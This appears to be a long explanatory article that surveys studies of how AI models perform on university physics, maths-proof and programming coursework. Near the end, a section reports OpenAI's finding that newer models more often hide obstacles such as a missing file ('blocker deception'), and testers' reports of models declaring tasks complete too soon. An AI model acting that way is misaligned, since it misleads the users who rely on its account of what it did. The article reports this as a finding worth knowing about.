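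Gemini alone did worse on less tidy or less familiar material. It solved 58.14% of 43 problems from another textbook, and between 60.61% and 71.21% of a subset of the original problems when the diagrams were hand-drawn. A student who photographs a sketch from a lecture should probably expect results closer to these than to 80%.

### Doctoral entrance exams in Iran

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four models from the same period as the later UCL tests. It used 433 four-option multiple-choice questions from the 2024 and 2025 national exams in electrical and computer engineering. In October 2025, the researchers asked each model every question once in Persian and once in English through Perplexity, a search and chat website.

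| Model | All questions | Text only | With a figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79.91% | 84.35% | 73.10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.41% | 82.82% | 71.64% |
| Grok 4 | 71.71% | 82.06% | 55.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.25% | 82.82% | 53.51% |

The four models scored nearly the same on text-only questions. Most of the difference between the top pair and the bottom pair comes from the 171 questions with figures, where scores were 11 to 29 points lower. Figures also seem to explain the low scores of Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in electrical engineering, where 61% of questions have a figure, compared with 23% in computer engineering. On the text-only electrical engineering questions, all four models scored between 80% and 87%.

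Questions with figures may also be harder in other ways. Nobody gave the models the same questions with the figures described in words, so part of the gap may be unrelated to reading figures.

### Why one study found 99% and the other 80%

ChatGPT-5.1 earned 99% of the marks on UCL's 18 questions, and GPT-5 answered 80% of the Iranian questions correctly. OpenAI released both models in 2025, so the difference in their ages is unlikely to explain much of the 19-point gap.

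Figures explain some of it. Leaving out the questions with figures raises GPT-5's score to 84%.

Partial credit explains some more of the gap, because the Iranian exams gave none. ChatGPT-5.1 gave 54 answers (18 questions, three runs each) and lost five marks. If the markers deducted whole marks, two to five answers lost marks, so 91% to 96% were completely right. Counting only completely right answers, the gap on text questions is about 6 to 12 percentage points.

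Much of what remains is probably due to the questions. The Iranian exams select doctoral students and cover 13 subject areas, from electromagnetics to operating systems. Many of these areas require specialised knowledge as well as calculation. GPT-5 scored only 67.5% on advanced networks, although just four of the 20 questions in that area have a figure.

The conditions also differed. In the Iranian study, the researchers asked for only the option number, although the models could reason before replying. Two other differences should have helped the models in that study. A random guess would be right a quarter of the time, and the researchers didn't turn off web search, even though the exams and their answers were public.

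Each model answered each question only once in each language. Depending on the model, 14% to 20% of questions were answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in the other. These differences cancelled out, so each model's total number of correct answers was almost the same in both languages, but a student who asks a single question can't rely on that.

Some of the official answers may also be wrong. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad removed seven ambiguous questions but otherwise accepted the official answers. All four models got the same 28 questions wrong in both languages. If the official answers to all 28 were wrong, dropping those questions would raise GPT-5's score from 80% to 85%. Most of them may just be hard, but nobody has checked whether their official answers are correct.

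### The newest results, and how many "errors" were real

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, Yale, September 2026) shows how much faulty questions and answer keys can matter. The researchers tested newer models on six existing collections of physics problems and asked physicists to examine the answers that automatic marking had rejected. UGPhysics, a collection of undergraduate exercises, is the closest of the six to coursework. The researchers sampled 100 of its text-only questions.

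In the run that the physicists examined, the automatic marker rejected 22 of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. The question or the answer key was at fault in 18 of these cases, the marker had rejected a correct answer in three, and the model was wrong in one.

One of the faulty keys is for a question about whether a mass on a spring can ever return to its resting position faster with less friction than the critical amount, which is the least that prevents overshooting. The key's answer was no. The model answered yes, which is correct because with less friction the mass can reach the resting position sooner and then swing past it. Whoever wrote the question may have meant "without overshooting", but left that condition out.

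After removing the 18 faulty questions and improving the marking, Ansari and colleagues ran each model four times on the remaining 82:

| Model | Average score before | Average score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 83.00% | 92.07% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.50% | 90.85% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.25% | 87.80% |

The physicists' review implies that GPT-5.6-Sol got 81 of the 82 sound questions right, or 99%, but its corrected score is 92%. The gap may arise partly because the physicists checked only rejected answers, so they would have missed any wrong answer that the first marker had accepted. The language model that marked the new runs may also have made mistakes. The real error rate on these questions is probably between 1% and 8%.

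Repeated attempts helped very little. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 93.90% of the sound questions at least once in four runs, barely above its average for a single run. Most of its rejected answers came from five questions, and a student who asked one of those again would have got another rejected answer.

Other collections had worse problems with marking. On PRISM-Physics, a set of more advanced problems, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 13.00% with the original marker and 94.59% after correction. The marker for a third collection, PHYBench, gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

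The physicists' verdicts were also uncertain. When two of them reviewed the same question, they agreed on the source of the error 71% of the time, and a third reviewer resolved the disagreements.

The mistakes that remained across the six collections were often in applying physics to the particular question. In a problem about light passing through two slits, GPT-5.6-Sol used a wavelength that the question excluded. In another, about a projectile that explodes in mid-air, it used the centre of mass to work out where the fragments land. The centre of mass follows a predictable path, but the fragments can land at different times, so their landing points don't show where it was at any one moment. The model made this mistake in all four attempts.

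Ansari and colleagues left out questions that need a figure, so these corrected scores don't cover them. The latest marked results for such questions are still the ones from 2025.

### Perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, with six problems worth seven marks each. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 out of 42 in 2025 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) announced scores of 100%, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*, an AFP report in The Standard. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

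InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to answer by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help and that the organisers marked the solutions. Separately, the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported a score of 42 out of 42 for each.

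These problems are far harder than most undergraduate exercises, so a perfect score is strong evidence of what the models can do, but weak evidence of how often they go wrong. A model with a 90% chance of solving each of six problems would solve all six 53% of the time, and one with a 61% chance would do so about 5% of the time. Companies can also choose which results to announce.

Coursework also tests different things from olympiads. Olympiad problems are self-contained, and the organisers check them carefully before the contest. A problem sheet may have a badly drawn circuit, an unstated sign convention or a method that only the lecturer uses. In late 2026, a model that gets a second-year mechanics problem wrong is more likely to have misread the figure or answered a slightly different question than to have been unable to do the mathematics.

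## How often does generated code meet a programming course's requirements?

Code for a programming course usually has to compile, which means that software can translate it into a form the computer can run. It also has to produce the right output and follow instructions about its structure. Chatbots now meet these requirements nearly every time on first-year work. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026) evaluated five chatbots on the tests from a Java course. Of the 30 programs the chatbots wrote, 28 scored at least 15 out of 16. The other two didn't compile and scored zero.

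The results for second- and third-year courses are much worse, but most of them come from older models that couldn't run their own code.

### The first results, from 2023

In early 2023, ChatGPT gave correct or partly correct answers to 55.6% of a set of questions from a widely used software testing textbook (Jalil, Rafi and colleagues, 2023, *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education*). This figure combines 49.4% fully correct answers with 6.2% partly correct ones. It covers 27 sub-questions, asked three times each, with all the parts of a question in the same chat. When each part had its own chat, the combined figure fell to 42.0%, perhaps because ChatGPT could no longer build on its earlier answers.

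ChatGPT was better at writing code than at reasoning about it. It did well on 83.3% of the questions that asked only for code and 31.3% of those that asked for both code and a concept, though there were only six code-only questions.

One question contained a faulty Java method for counting the numbers in a list that are odd or positive. The method treats a number as odd if dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1. In Java, dividing −3 by 2 leaves a remainder of −1, so the method misses negative odd numbers. ChatGPT overlooked this and suggested checking whether the list existed. It found the fault only after the researchers told it that a missing list was not the problem.

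In *ChatGPT in the Classroom*, Joshi, Ataullah and colleagues (2023) called ChatGPT "highly unreliable" after it answered 56.9% of 645 computer science questions correctly. They reported a score of 53.8% on coding questions, but that figure evidently leaves out 70 popular job-interview problems, of which ChatGPT solved 65. Including them would raise the coding score to about 73%.

Joshi and colleagues link the high score on the interview problems to their prompt, which told ChatGPT that it was a student preparing for interviews. They used that prompt only for those 70 problems, so they can't separate its effect from that of the problems. Solutions to such popular problems were probably in ChatGPT's training text, which may also have raised the score.

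In another early test, *Tackling Students’ Coding Assignments with LLMs*, Dingle and Kruliš (2024) gave the November 2023 version of GPT-4 real coursework, 559 exercises from the autograder at Charles University in Prague. GPT-4's first program for each exercise passed every test on 38.5% of them. With partial credit for the tests it passed, its average score was 50.6%.

The share of exercises solved rose to more than 55% when GPT-4 wrote five programs for each and only the best one counted. This measure is realistic here because the autograder accepts several submissions from each student and keeps the highest score, so a student doesn't need to know which program is right.

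GPT-4's scores fell steadily through the degree. Its best of five programs averaged 86% on first-semester exercises, less than 50% by the fourth semester and less than 20% at master's level. It rarely completed a program of more than 150 to 200 lines, and on longer tasks it often wrote only a sketch or solved only part of the problem.

### Five chatbots on a first-year Java course

The course that Lepp and Kaimre studied, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, teaches object-oriented programming to about 300 students a year. In this style of programming, a program consists of classes, each describing a kind of object and what it can do. In one test, students write a program for renting out equipment, with classes for people, laptops and tablets. Marks depend on details such as which variables other classes can access.

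Lepp and Kaimre chose the five chatbots that their students used most. They gave each one the original tasks in Estonian, with no extra instructions, and kept only its first answer. The course instructor marked the answers using the normal scheme. The tasks were three versions of each programming test and ten exam questions from each topic set. Lepp and Kaimre had used the same tasks a year earlier to test ChatGPT and Copilot, so the results from the two years are directly comparable.

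| | Test 1 (of 16) | Test 2 (of 16) | Exam (of 33) | Total (of 65) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15.00 | 31.01 | 61.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.50 | 60.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.00 | 16.00 | 30.73 | 62.73 |
| M365 Copilot | 10.67 | 16.00 | 29.49 | 56.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.00 | 10.67 | 30.95 | 57.62 |
| Student average | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.90 | 54.90 |
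| ChatGPT in 2025 | 14.65 | 12.13 | 23.82 | 50.60 |
| Copilot in 2025 | 15.85 | 14.87 | 27.13 | 57.85 |

The last column adds up the three averages. All five chatbots beat the students' average total, but Copilot scored below the student average on the first test, and Claude did on the second.

ChatGPT's exam average changed the most, rising from 23.82 to 31.01 out of 33. The 2025 average would have put it in the bottom quarter of students, but a year later it was in the top quarter. None of the chatbots reached the top tenth.

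On the first programming test, ChatGPT's lead over the students is smaller than it looks from the averages. The median student score was 15.7, so half the class did about as well as ChatGPT or better. A minority of low scores pulled the students' average down to 14.61. Some of those scores may also have come from programs that didn't compile, since students face the same rule.

### The two programs that scored zero

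Copilot's failed program had a mistake in its quotation marks. Java uses double quotes around text and single quotes around a single character. The program had to print an apostrophe after a registration number, but Copilot wrote the apostrophe between two single quotes, as `'''`, which is not valid Java. Either `"'"` or `'\''` would have worked.

With that line fixed, the program would have scored 15. It would still have lost a mark because some of its classes didn't reuse a method from their parent class, which the task required them to do.

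Claude's failed program lacked an import statement, a line at the top of a Java file that tells the compiler where to find library code. With that line added, the program would have earned full marks.

Claude's three programs for the second test scored 0, 16 and 16, so its average of 10.67 reflects one program that scored zero rather than three that each lacked a third of their features. Copilot's three programs for the first test scored 16, 16 and 0. That test has a pass mark of 12, so a student using Copilot would have either received full marks or failed, depending on which program they happened to get.

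A single failure can also hide an improvement. Copilot's total fell from 57.85 in 2025 to 56.16 in 2026, but would have risen to 61.16 with the quotation marks repaired.

Two failures in 30 programs is a rate of about 7%, but with so few programs, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 22%. Each chatbot also attempted each version only once, so the results don't show whether the same mistakes would recur.

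The zeros mostly measure the risk of handing in code without running it. Students can compile and correct their programs during the 105-minute test, whereas the chatbots' first answers were marked without correction. Compiling either program would have immediately produced an error message.

### Mistakes that running the program may not reveal

The programs that compiled lost marks mainly on details. In all three versions of the first test, ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not specify the file encoding, which tells Java how to read letters such as õ. In all three versions of the second test, ChatGPT made methods public, so other classes could use them, when they should have been private. It had made the same mistake in 2025. The task only implied this requirement, which may be why ChatGPT missed it.

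A public method gives the same output as a private one, so a student who only checked the output wouldn't notice the difference. To find this kind of error, the student has to compare the code with the instructions line by line.

The exam tested concepts more directly, and the chatbots made several mistakes about interfaces and abstract classes. An interface lists methods for classes to implement. An abstract class is a partly finished class that other classes, called subclasses, can complete. Suppose the interface `Shape` requires a method `area`, and the abstract class `Figure` implements `Shape`. `Figure` doesn't need to contain `area`, because a subclass such as `Square` can supply it.

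DeepSeek, Copilot and Claude wrongly answered that an abstract class that implements an interface must provide all the interface's methods itself. All the chatbots except ChatGPT also wrongly said that a class must implement an interface if it has a method with the same name as one of the interface's methods. All five said that interfaces can't contain constants, although they can.

Yet the same chatbots used interfaces and abstract classes successfully in their programs. This is possible because in the equipment-rental task, for example, the programmer must write an abstract class that implements an interface and define the required method in that class. A chatbot that would wrongly state that an abstract class must always do this will still write the correct code.

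The other persistent problem was images. Some exam questions showed pictures and asked which Java code had produced them, or which picture a piece of code would produce. ChatGPT averaged 1.4 out of 2 on these questions and Gemini averaged only 0.8. They accounted for more than half the exam marks that Gemini lost. In one case, a chatbot described a black square below a red circle when the picture had them the other way round. The chatbots could often describe the right picture but couldn't pick it out of the screenshot.

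Some of the problems from 2025 had almost disappeared by 2026. In 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot got every question about stacks wrong. A stack is a list in which the last item added is the first to come out, so adding 2, 3 and 7 and then removing one item leaves 2 and 3. In 2026, the only mistake on data structures was one wrong ordering by Gemini. Every chatbot still lost marks on the long final question, partly because they often gave only one valid option when the question required all of them.

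### Data-structures exams with five attempts per question

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, April 2025) reports much lower scores. The main models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are from mid-2024, so the results show what students could get from language models two years ago.

The questions come from exams that Tel Aviv University set between 2001 and 2018. Most are about the theory behind programs, such as how a method's running time grows with the amount of data. Gabay and colleagues picked 200 questions at random and asked each one five times with a plain prompt and five times with an instruction to work step by step.

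| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice, all attempts | 56.71% | 61.53% |
| Multiple choice, right in at least three of five attempts | 57.94% | 63.53% |
| Short answers, all attempts | 46.67% | 49.33% |
| Short answers, right in at least three of five attempts | 43.33% | 46.67% |

Random guessing would have scored about 28% on the multiple-choice questions. The instruction to work step by step made little difference.

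Taking the majority of five attempts barely helped, and it slightly lowered the score on the short answers. Most of Claude's results were the same all five times, whether right or wrong, so a student who asked again would usually have got an answer of the same quality. This may be partly because Gabay and colleagues ran Claude at a low temperature.

Scores depended more on the topic than on the prompt. The two models scored between 65% and 80% on arrays and linked lists, which are basic ways to store a sequence of items. They scored between 34% and 40% on amortised analysis, which works out the average time an operation takes over a long series. For example, a program may store items in an array and, whenever the array fills up, copy everything into a new one twice as large. Most additions are fast and a few are very slow, but the average time stays low. Only 14 questions covered amortised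 analysis, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The short-answer scores are also uncertain. Gabay and colleagues marked only half of those answers, probably about 15 questions, and did so by hand. For multiple choice they checked only the option selected, although many of the original questions also required a short explanation. They limited Claude's replies to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some of its reasoning.

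The gap between ChatGPT's 94% on the Tartu exam and GPT-4o's 57% in Tel Aviv comes from both the models and the questions. ChatGPT scored 72% on the same Tartu exam in 2025, which suggests that the model matters a great deal. But the Tel Aviv questions are probably harder for any model, and Gabay and colleagues didn't test a newer model on them.

### Second- and third-year assignments

More advanced assignments are often standard problems in disguise, with an unusual condition added. Catir, Claesson and Tsoupidi (2025), in *Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems*, tested whether models could solve such problems. They took nine problems from second- and third-year courses in Stockholm and Athens and added three introductory ones for comparison. GitHub Copilot, CodePal (which runs on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), Llama 3 and Mistral Nemo each wrote programs for every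 problem in Python, Java and C. The researchers ran each program on 1,000 random test cases.

About three-quarters of the introductory programs passed all 1,000 tests. Only three of the 108 advanced programs did, and GitHub Copilot wrote all three. Two of them, one in Python and one in Java, solved a version of the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of places. Copilot's C program for the same problem passed none of the tests.

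One of the failed problems involves packing belongings into as few boxes as possible. Each item has a weight, and every box has the same weight limit. Copilot's Python program takes the items in order and puts each one into the current box if it fits. Otherwise, it starts a new box and never goes back to earlier ones, even if they still have room.

Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the items weigh 6, 5, 4 and 5 kg, in that order. The program puts the 6 kg item in the first box, the 5 kg and 4 kg items in the second and the last 5 kg item in a third. Two boxes would be enough, with the 6 kg and 4 kg items in one and both 5 kg items in the other. The program gave the right number of boxes in 754 of the 1,000 tests, so a student who tried it on a few examples could think it was correct. Catir and colleagues also asked for an algorithm that always finds the best answer, but got another shortcut.

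A different problem is to find the fewest steps needed to set several televisions to the same channel without changing the same television twice in a row. Two programs that ignored the rule against consecutive changes still passed 96.4% of the tests. If a course used 20 random tests of this kind, such a program would have about a 48% chance of passing them all.

In contrast, several programs for a problem about electrical outlets named the right algorithm but passed no tests, mostly because they mishandled a condition about where the network had to start. Because a program can also pass 96% of the tests while omitting a whole requirement, the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how much of a problem a program has solved.

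Catir and colleagues were more lenient than the Tartu markers about small faults. Before testing, they corrected how some programs printed their answers and added a missing import to one. At Tartu, the missing import alone would have meant a zero. The low scores on the advanced problems come mainly from wrong algorithms and ignored conditions, which these repairs can't fix.

These results are also old, since all four tools date from 2024 or earlier. Each tool wrote its program without running it. Nine problems are too few to represent two years of a degree, but chance alone doesn't explain the large gap between the introductory and advanced programs.

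### Agents that run their own code

An agent can compile its program, read the error message and try again, so it should catch a missing import or a stray quotation mark. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives some idea of how much this helps, though it covers an exam in office software, where models write code to produce documents. When Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 could run and repair their code, 98% to 99% of it ran. Their scores rose from about 36% for a single answer to 68.8% for Codex and 53.0% for Claude Code.

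The agents also had more tools and up to an hour per task, so the ability to run code may explain only part of the improvement. The marks they still lost were often for exact details, such as the name of a text style or the colour of an object. ChatGPT made a similar mistake at Tartu when it wrote public methods, because the code ran but didn't follow the instructions.

Agents still have trouble with larger systems. *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Evaluating Project-Level System Construction in Computer Science* has 100 tasks in which a model can run commands and edit files for up to 50 rounds. GPT-5.2 did best, averaging 55.5% over four runs. It scored 77.63% on the 19 application tasks but only 36.46% on the 48 systems tasks, which involve software that other programs depend on. ChatGPT-5.2 scored at least 15 out of 16 on every programming test at Tartu, so strong first-year results are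 weak evidence of how well a model will do this kind of work. These tasks may be harder than coursework, but agents had similar trouble with the long projects in *LoopsBench*, many of which were university labs.

sys-intelligence's *SysEduBench* is closer to what a teacher of an upper-level course would want to know. It combines real university exams on computer systems with programming labs, in which agents write and debug code and the course's own tests mark the result. The same model can therefore take an exam on operating systems and then try to build part of one.

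Code can meet a poor requirement and still be useless. In the course described in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), students used agents to build systems larger than they could have written by hand. The course set a target for the amount of code, and students reached it with code that did nothing. The researchers plan to base future targets on what the system must do.

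## When an answer is right, is it also complete?

Recent models leave out little when they answer ordinary coursework questions, but they do less well on proofs. Experts marked proofs that five models from 2025 had written for advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems. They accepted about two-thirds, and even an accepted proof could have a small gap.

An otherwise correct answer can leave out a case, a step or a justification. It can also hide the fact that the model never finished part of the work. The exercise on x′ = x − x³, which asks for all the equilibria and their stability, gives an example of each:

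| Omission | What the answer contains | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing case | 0 is unstable and 1 is stable | The equilibrium at −1 |
| Missing step | The equilibria are −1, 0 and 1 | Their stability |
| Missing justification | −1 and 1 are stable and 0 is unstable | Any reason for these verdicts |
| Unreported unfinished work | The full answer, with reasons | The fact that a simulation the student had also asked for crashed |

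A student can spot a missing step by comparing the answer with the question. A missing case is harder to notice because the answer doesn't show how many cases there should be. If a simulation crashed and the answer leaves that out, the student may be unable to tell from the text.

### One option when the question asks for all of them

The Java exam at the University of Tartu ended with a long question worth six of the 33 marks. One version gave students code in three files, with gaps that could each be filled with a single word or left blank. Students had to list every option that worked, explain their choices and point out where one choice depended on another. Lepp and Kaimre found that the chatbots often gave only one valid option, such as the keyword `public`.

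A simplified version shows how much this can miss. Suppose an abstract class `Building` declares a method `area` without any code, and a subclass in the same package, `ApartmentBuilding`, supplies the code. The task is to choose the access keyword in front of `area` in each class. The keyword `public` makes a method available everywhere, `protected` limits it to subclasses and the same package, and a blank limits it to the same package. Java doesn't let a subclass make a method less accessible than it is in the parent class, so these combinations work:

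| In `Building` | In `ApartmentBuilding` |
| --- | --- |
| `public` | `public` |
| `protected` | `protected` or `public` |
| Blank | Blank, `protected` or `public` |

An answer with `public` in both places is correct, but it gives only one of the six options that work. Running the program would confirm that option without revealing the other five.

In the real exam, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude each failed at least once to list all the suitable access keywords. The chatbots also left out some suitable kinds of class. ChatGPT sometimes gave only an ordinary class, DeepSeek and Claude gave only an abstract class, and Gemini and Copilot didn't mention interfaces. Because all five left out interfaces at some point, a student who compared several chatbots' answers could still have missed them.

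The answers lost few marks for these omissions. Average scores on the long question ranged from 5.05 out of 6 for Copilot to 5.73 for Gemini, and some of the lost marks were for false statements.

Lepp and Kaimre didn't ask the chatbots "Are there any other options?" A student could easily ask this follow-up, and the chatbots might then have given some of the options they had missed.

### The direction of an induced current

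One of the UCL physics questions seems to be a clear case of a missing step. A square loop of wire with sides of length L lies a distance d to the right of a long straight wire, which carries a current I downwards. The student has to find the magnetic flux through the loop, which is the total magnetic field passing through it. In the next part, the student has to find the voltage when the loop moves to the right at speed v, and whether the resulting current flows clockwise or anticlockwise. In the last part, the student has to say what happens if the loop moves downwards instead.

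The field at a distance r from the wire is μ₀I/(2πr), where μ₀ is a constant. Adding this up across the loop gives a flux of (μ₀IL/2π) ln((d + L)/d). The flux falls as the loop moves away, which produces a voltage of μ₀IL²v/(2πd(d + L)). If the loop moves downwards, it stays at the same distance from the wire, so the flux doesn't change and there is no voltage.

The remaining step is to find the direction of the induced current. The magnetic field points out of the page to the right of a downward current. This field weakens through the loop as the loop moves away, and the induced current opposes the change by flowing anticlockwise, which produces a field out of the page inside the loop. If the current in the straight wire flowed upwards, the induced current would flow clockwise.

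In the first test by Donaldson and colleagues, nearly every model lost only the mark for the direction. The researchers write that the models fell back on an "inverted" rule of thumb, which suggests that many gave the wrong direction instead of leaving it out. Either mistake loses one mark, so the scores don't show which one a model made.

A student who rereads the question will notice if an answer gives no direction, but a wrong direction is harder to notice because the answer looks complete. The newest models in the late-2025 test got the direction right only some of the time.

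Models lost marks on another electromagnetism question because they didn't state that light is an electromagnetic wave. Donaldson and colleagues attribute this largely to a peculiarity of the mark scheme rather than a misunderstanding of the physics. The prompt didn't specify which points would earn marks. It also limited descriptive answers to 200 words, which may have led models to leave out facts that seemed obvious.

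Whether this was a real omission depends on what the question was testing. If students had to show that light is an electromagnetic wave, an answer without that statement is missing its conclusion. If they could take the fact for granted, any physicist reading the answer could supply it. Donaldson and colleagues call the statement an assumed fact in one place and a deduction in another, so taking marks off may have been less unreasonable than they suggest.

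### An unproved step and a false one

A proof has to justify its result, so it can be incomplete even if every sentence in it is true. A short exercise in *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate this. It comes from graph theory, the study of networks of points joined by lines. The task is to prove that if every point in a network has the same odd number of lines, the number of points is even.

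Let n be the number of points, r the number of lines at each point, and m the total number of lines. Counting the line ends at every point gives nr. Each line has two ends, so this count is also 2m, which is even. The product of two odd numbers is odd, so if r is odd, n must be even.

Here are three versions of the middle of this proof:

| What the proof says | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| nr is even because each line has two ends | True and proved |
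| nr is even | True but unproved |
| nr is even because every network has an even number of lines | False, since two points joined by one line are a network |

The version with an unproved step can be fixed by adding one sentence, but the version with a false step needs a different argument, even though its conclusion is true. A reader who can't supply the missing proof won't know whether the unproved step is true or false.

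### How experts scored models' proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) built this distinction into its marking. A complete and correct proof scored 1. A proof with a small oversight, such as a missing special case or a minor point not fully justified, scored 0.9. A small error that didn't affect the rest of the argument reduced the score to 0.75, and more serious problems reduced it to 0.5, 0.25 or 0.

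Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems from ten areas of mathematics, mostly at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. The models were instructed to be as rigorous and precise as possible. Forty-eight people with PhD-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs. Two experts marked the proofs for each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

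A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86.4% of the problems and GPT-5 Pro on 76.8%. The overall pass rate for the five models was 67.7%, which implies an average of about 58% for the other three: Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3-deep-research and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Technical failures may have lowered these rates, because a model that returned nothing after three retries scored zero.

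Since 0.9 was enough to pass, a proof could pass with a small gap. The share of fully complete proofs can't be higher than the pass rate and is probably lower.

Results varied widely between areas. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every problem about differential equations. In combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging objects, Gemini passed on 72.7%, Claude on 27.3% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 9.1%. These percentages would fit a set of 11 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek is too large to attribute to chance.

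Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that proofs about differential equations often follow a known method, whereas proofs in combinatorics often require the writer to invent a new object or arrangement. This fits the results, but they didn't test it directly, which would mean comparing problems that have a known method with problems that require invention within one area.

Some answers failed because they left out cases. One algorithms problem concerned networks of any size, including infinite ones, but models assumed that the network was finite so that their argument would terminate. Such a proof may be sound for finite networks, but it doesn't prove the statement in the question.

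Other failures looked like small gaps but were false steps, so extra explanation couldn't rescue the proof. In analysis, the theory behind calculus, models sometimes confused two kinds of convergence. For example, xⁿ shrinks towards 0 as n grows for every x between 0 and 1, but this doesn't mean that some n makes xⁿ smaller than 0.1 for all these values of x at once. Whatever n is, xⁿ is still above 0.1 when x is close enough to 1.

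Nader and colleagues tested harder material on a much smaller scale. Their graduate section has 11 proofs, most of them based on a standard textbook, Reinhard Diestel's *Graph Theory*. Three experienced teachers marked every answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, then decided separately whether to count it as correct.

When the models got only the question, the teachers accepted 81% of GPT-5's proofs, 21% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, 12% of Mistral Large 3's, 9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and none of Llama 3.3 70B's. GPT-5's score equals about nine of the 11 proofs. With so few problems, its true success rate on this kind of question could plausibly be from 48% to 98%.

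The comparison also favoured GPT-5, which ran at its medium reasoning setting, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small, fast model whose extended reasoning is off by default. Still, Claude's low score matches the earlier study, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave passing answers to only 15.8% of 19 graph theory problems.

Models that started well on one of the 11 problems failed to solve it. The problem involves networks that stay in one piece after the removal of any two points, and the proof requires finding four loops that each have an odd number of lines. If the network has one odd loop and a point outside it, the Fan Lemma gives three separate paths from that point to the loop, like three spokes.

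Any two of the spokes divide the original loop into two arcs, and each arc forms a new loop with those spokes. Together, the two new loops are as long as the original loop plus twice the two spokes' combined length. That total is odd, so exactly one of the new loops is odd. There are three ways to choose two spokes, so there are three new odd loops, or four counting the original.

According to Nader and colleagues, the models understood the idea of using the Fan Lemma but didn't complete the construction of all four loops. An answer that finds the spokes and then one new odd loop may contain no false statement, but it proves the existence of only two of the four odd loops required.

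Across all 11 problems, however, the most common failure was a mistake in applying the right method. Incomplete reasoning was less common. The markers had to choose one label for each failed proof, so some proofs with mistakes may also have had gaps.

Better models have since replaced those in both studies. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 382 high-school competition problems with known answers. A solution counted only if it reached the right answer and justified it completely. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on 93.4% of the problems, GPT-5.4 on 86.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60.7%. However, models marked the solutions, and model markers often disagree with experts about proofs.

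### Unfinished work that the model doesn't mention

Suppose a student asks an agent to fit a curve to the measurements from three experiments, but one data file is missing. The agent could ask for the file, or use the other two and tell the student that the third is missing. It could also use the other two and write a report that never mentions the third. Every calculation in that report might be right, but the student would wrongly believe that the curve was fitted to all three experiments.

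OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports more omissions of this sort in the company's two latest models than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most of OpenAI's other tests of model behaviour, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is anything that stops a task from going ahead.

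OpenAI's two tests can't show how often this happens in coursework, but they suggest that students shouldn't expect the problem to disappear as models improve. OpenAI also reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. A student could similarly ask an agent to list everything it couldn't open, run or finish, though nobody has tested that request on coursework.

Users have also complained. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that early testers saw the models declare tasks complete too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but it accepted that the user experience could be better. Stopping early had already been a problem on the long projects in *LoopsBench*, where the best agent solved more tasks when an outer program sent it back to unfinished work.

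The graduate proofs also produced few answers stating that the model couldn't or wouldn't solve the problem. Nader and colleagues had a category for such answers, but none of the 55 answers to the plain questions fell into it, even though the teachers rejected most of the 55 and accepted none from Llama.

An agent that tries to open a missing file gets an error message, so it can report the problem, but a model that writes a faulty proof may have no sign that anything is wrong. Asking the model to list the gaps in its proof will help only if it can find them.

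### Is a short answer a fault?

Length is a poor guide to completeness. GPT-5's graduate proofs averaged 243 words, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's averaged 3,976 words and passed about a quarter as often. The teachers said they had trouble finding the main argument in Gemini's answers. When prompted to reason step by step, Gemini averaged 7,611 words, and the share of its proofs that the teachers accepted fell from 21% to 18%.

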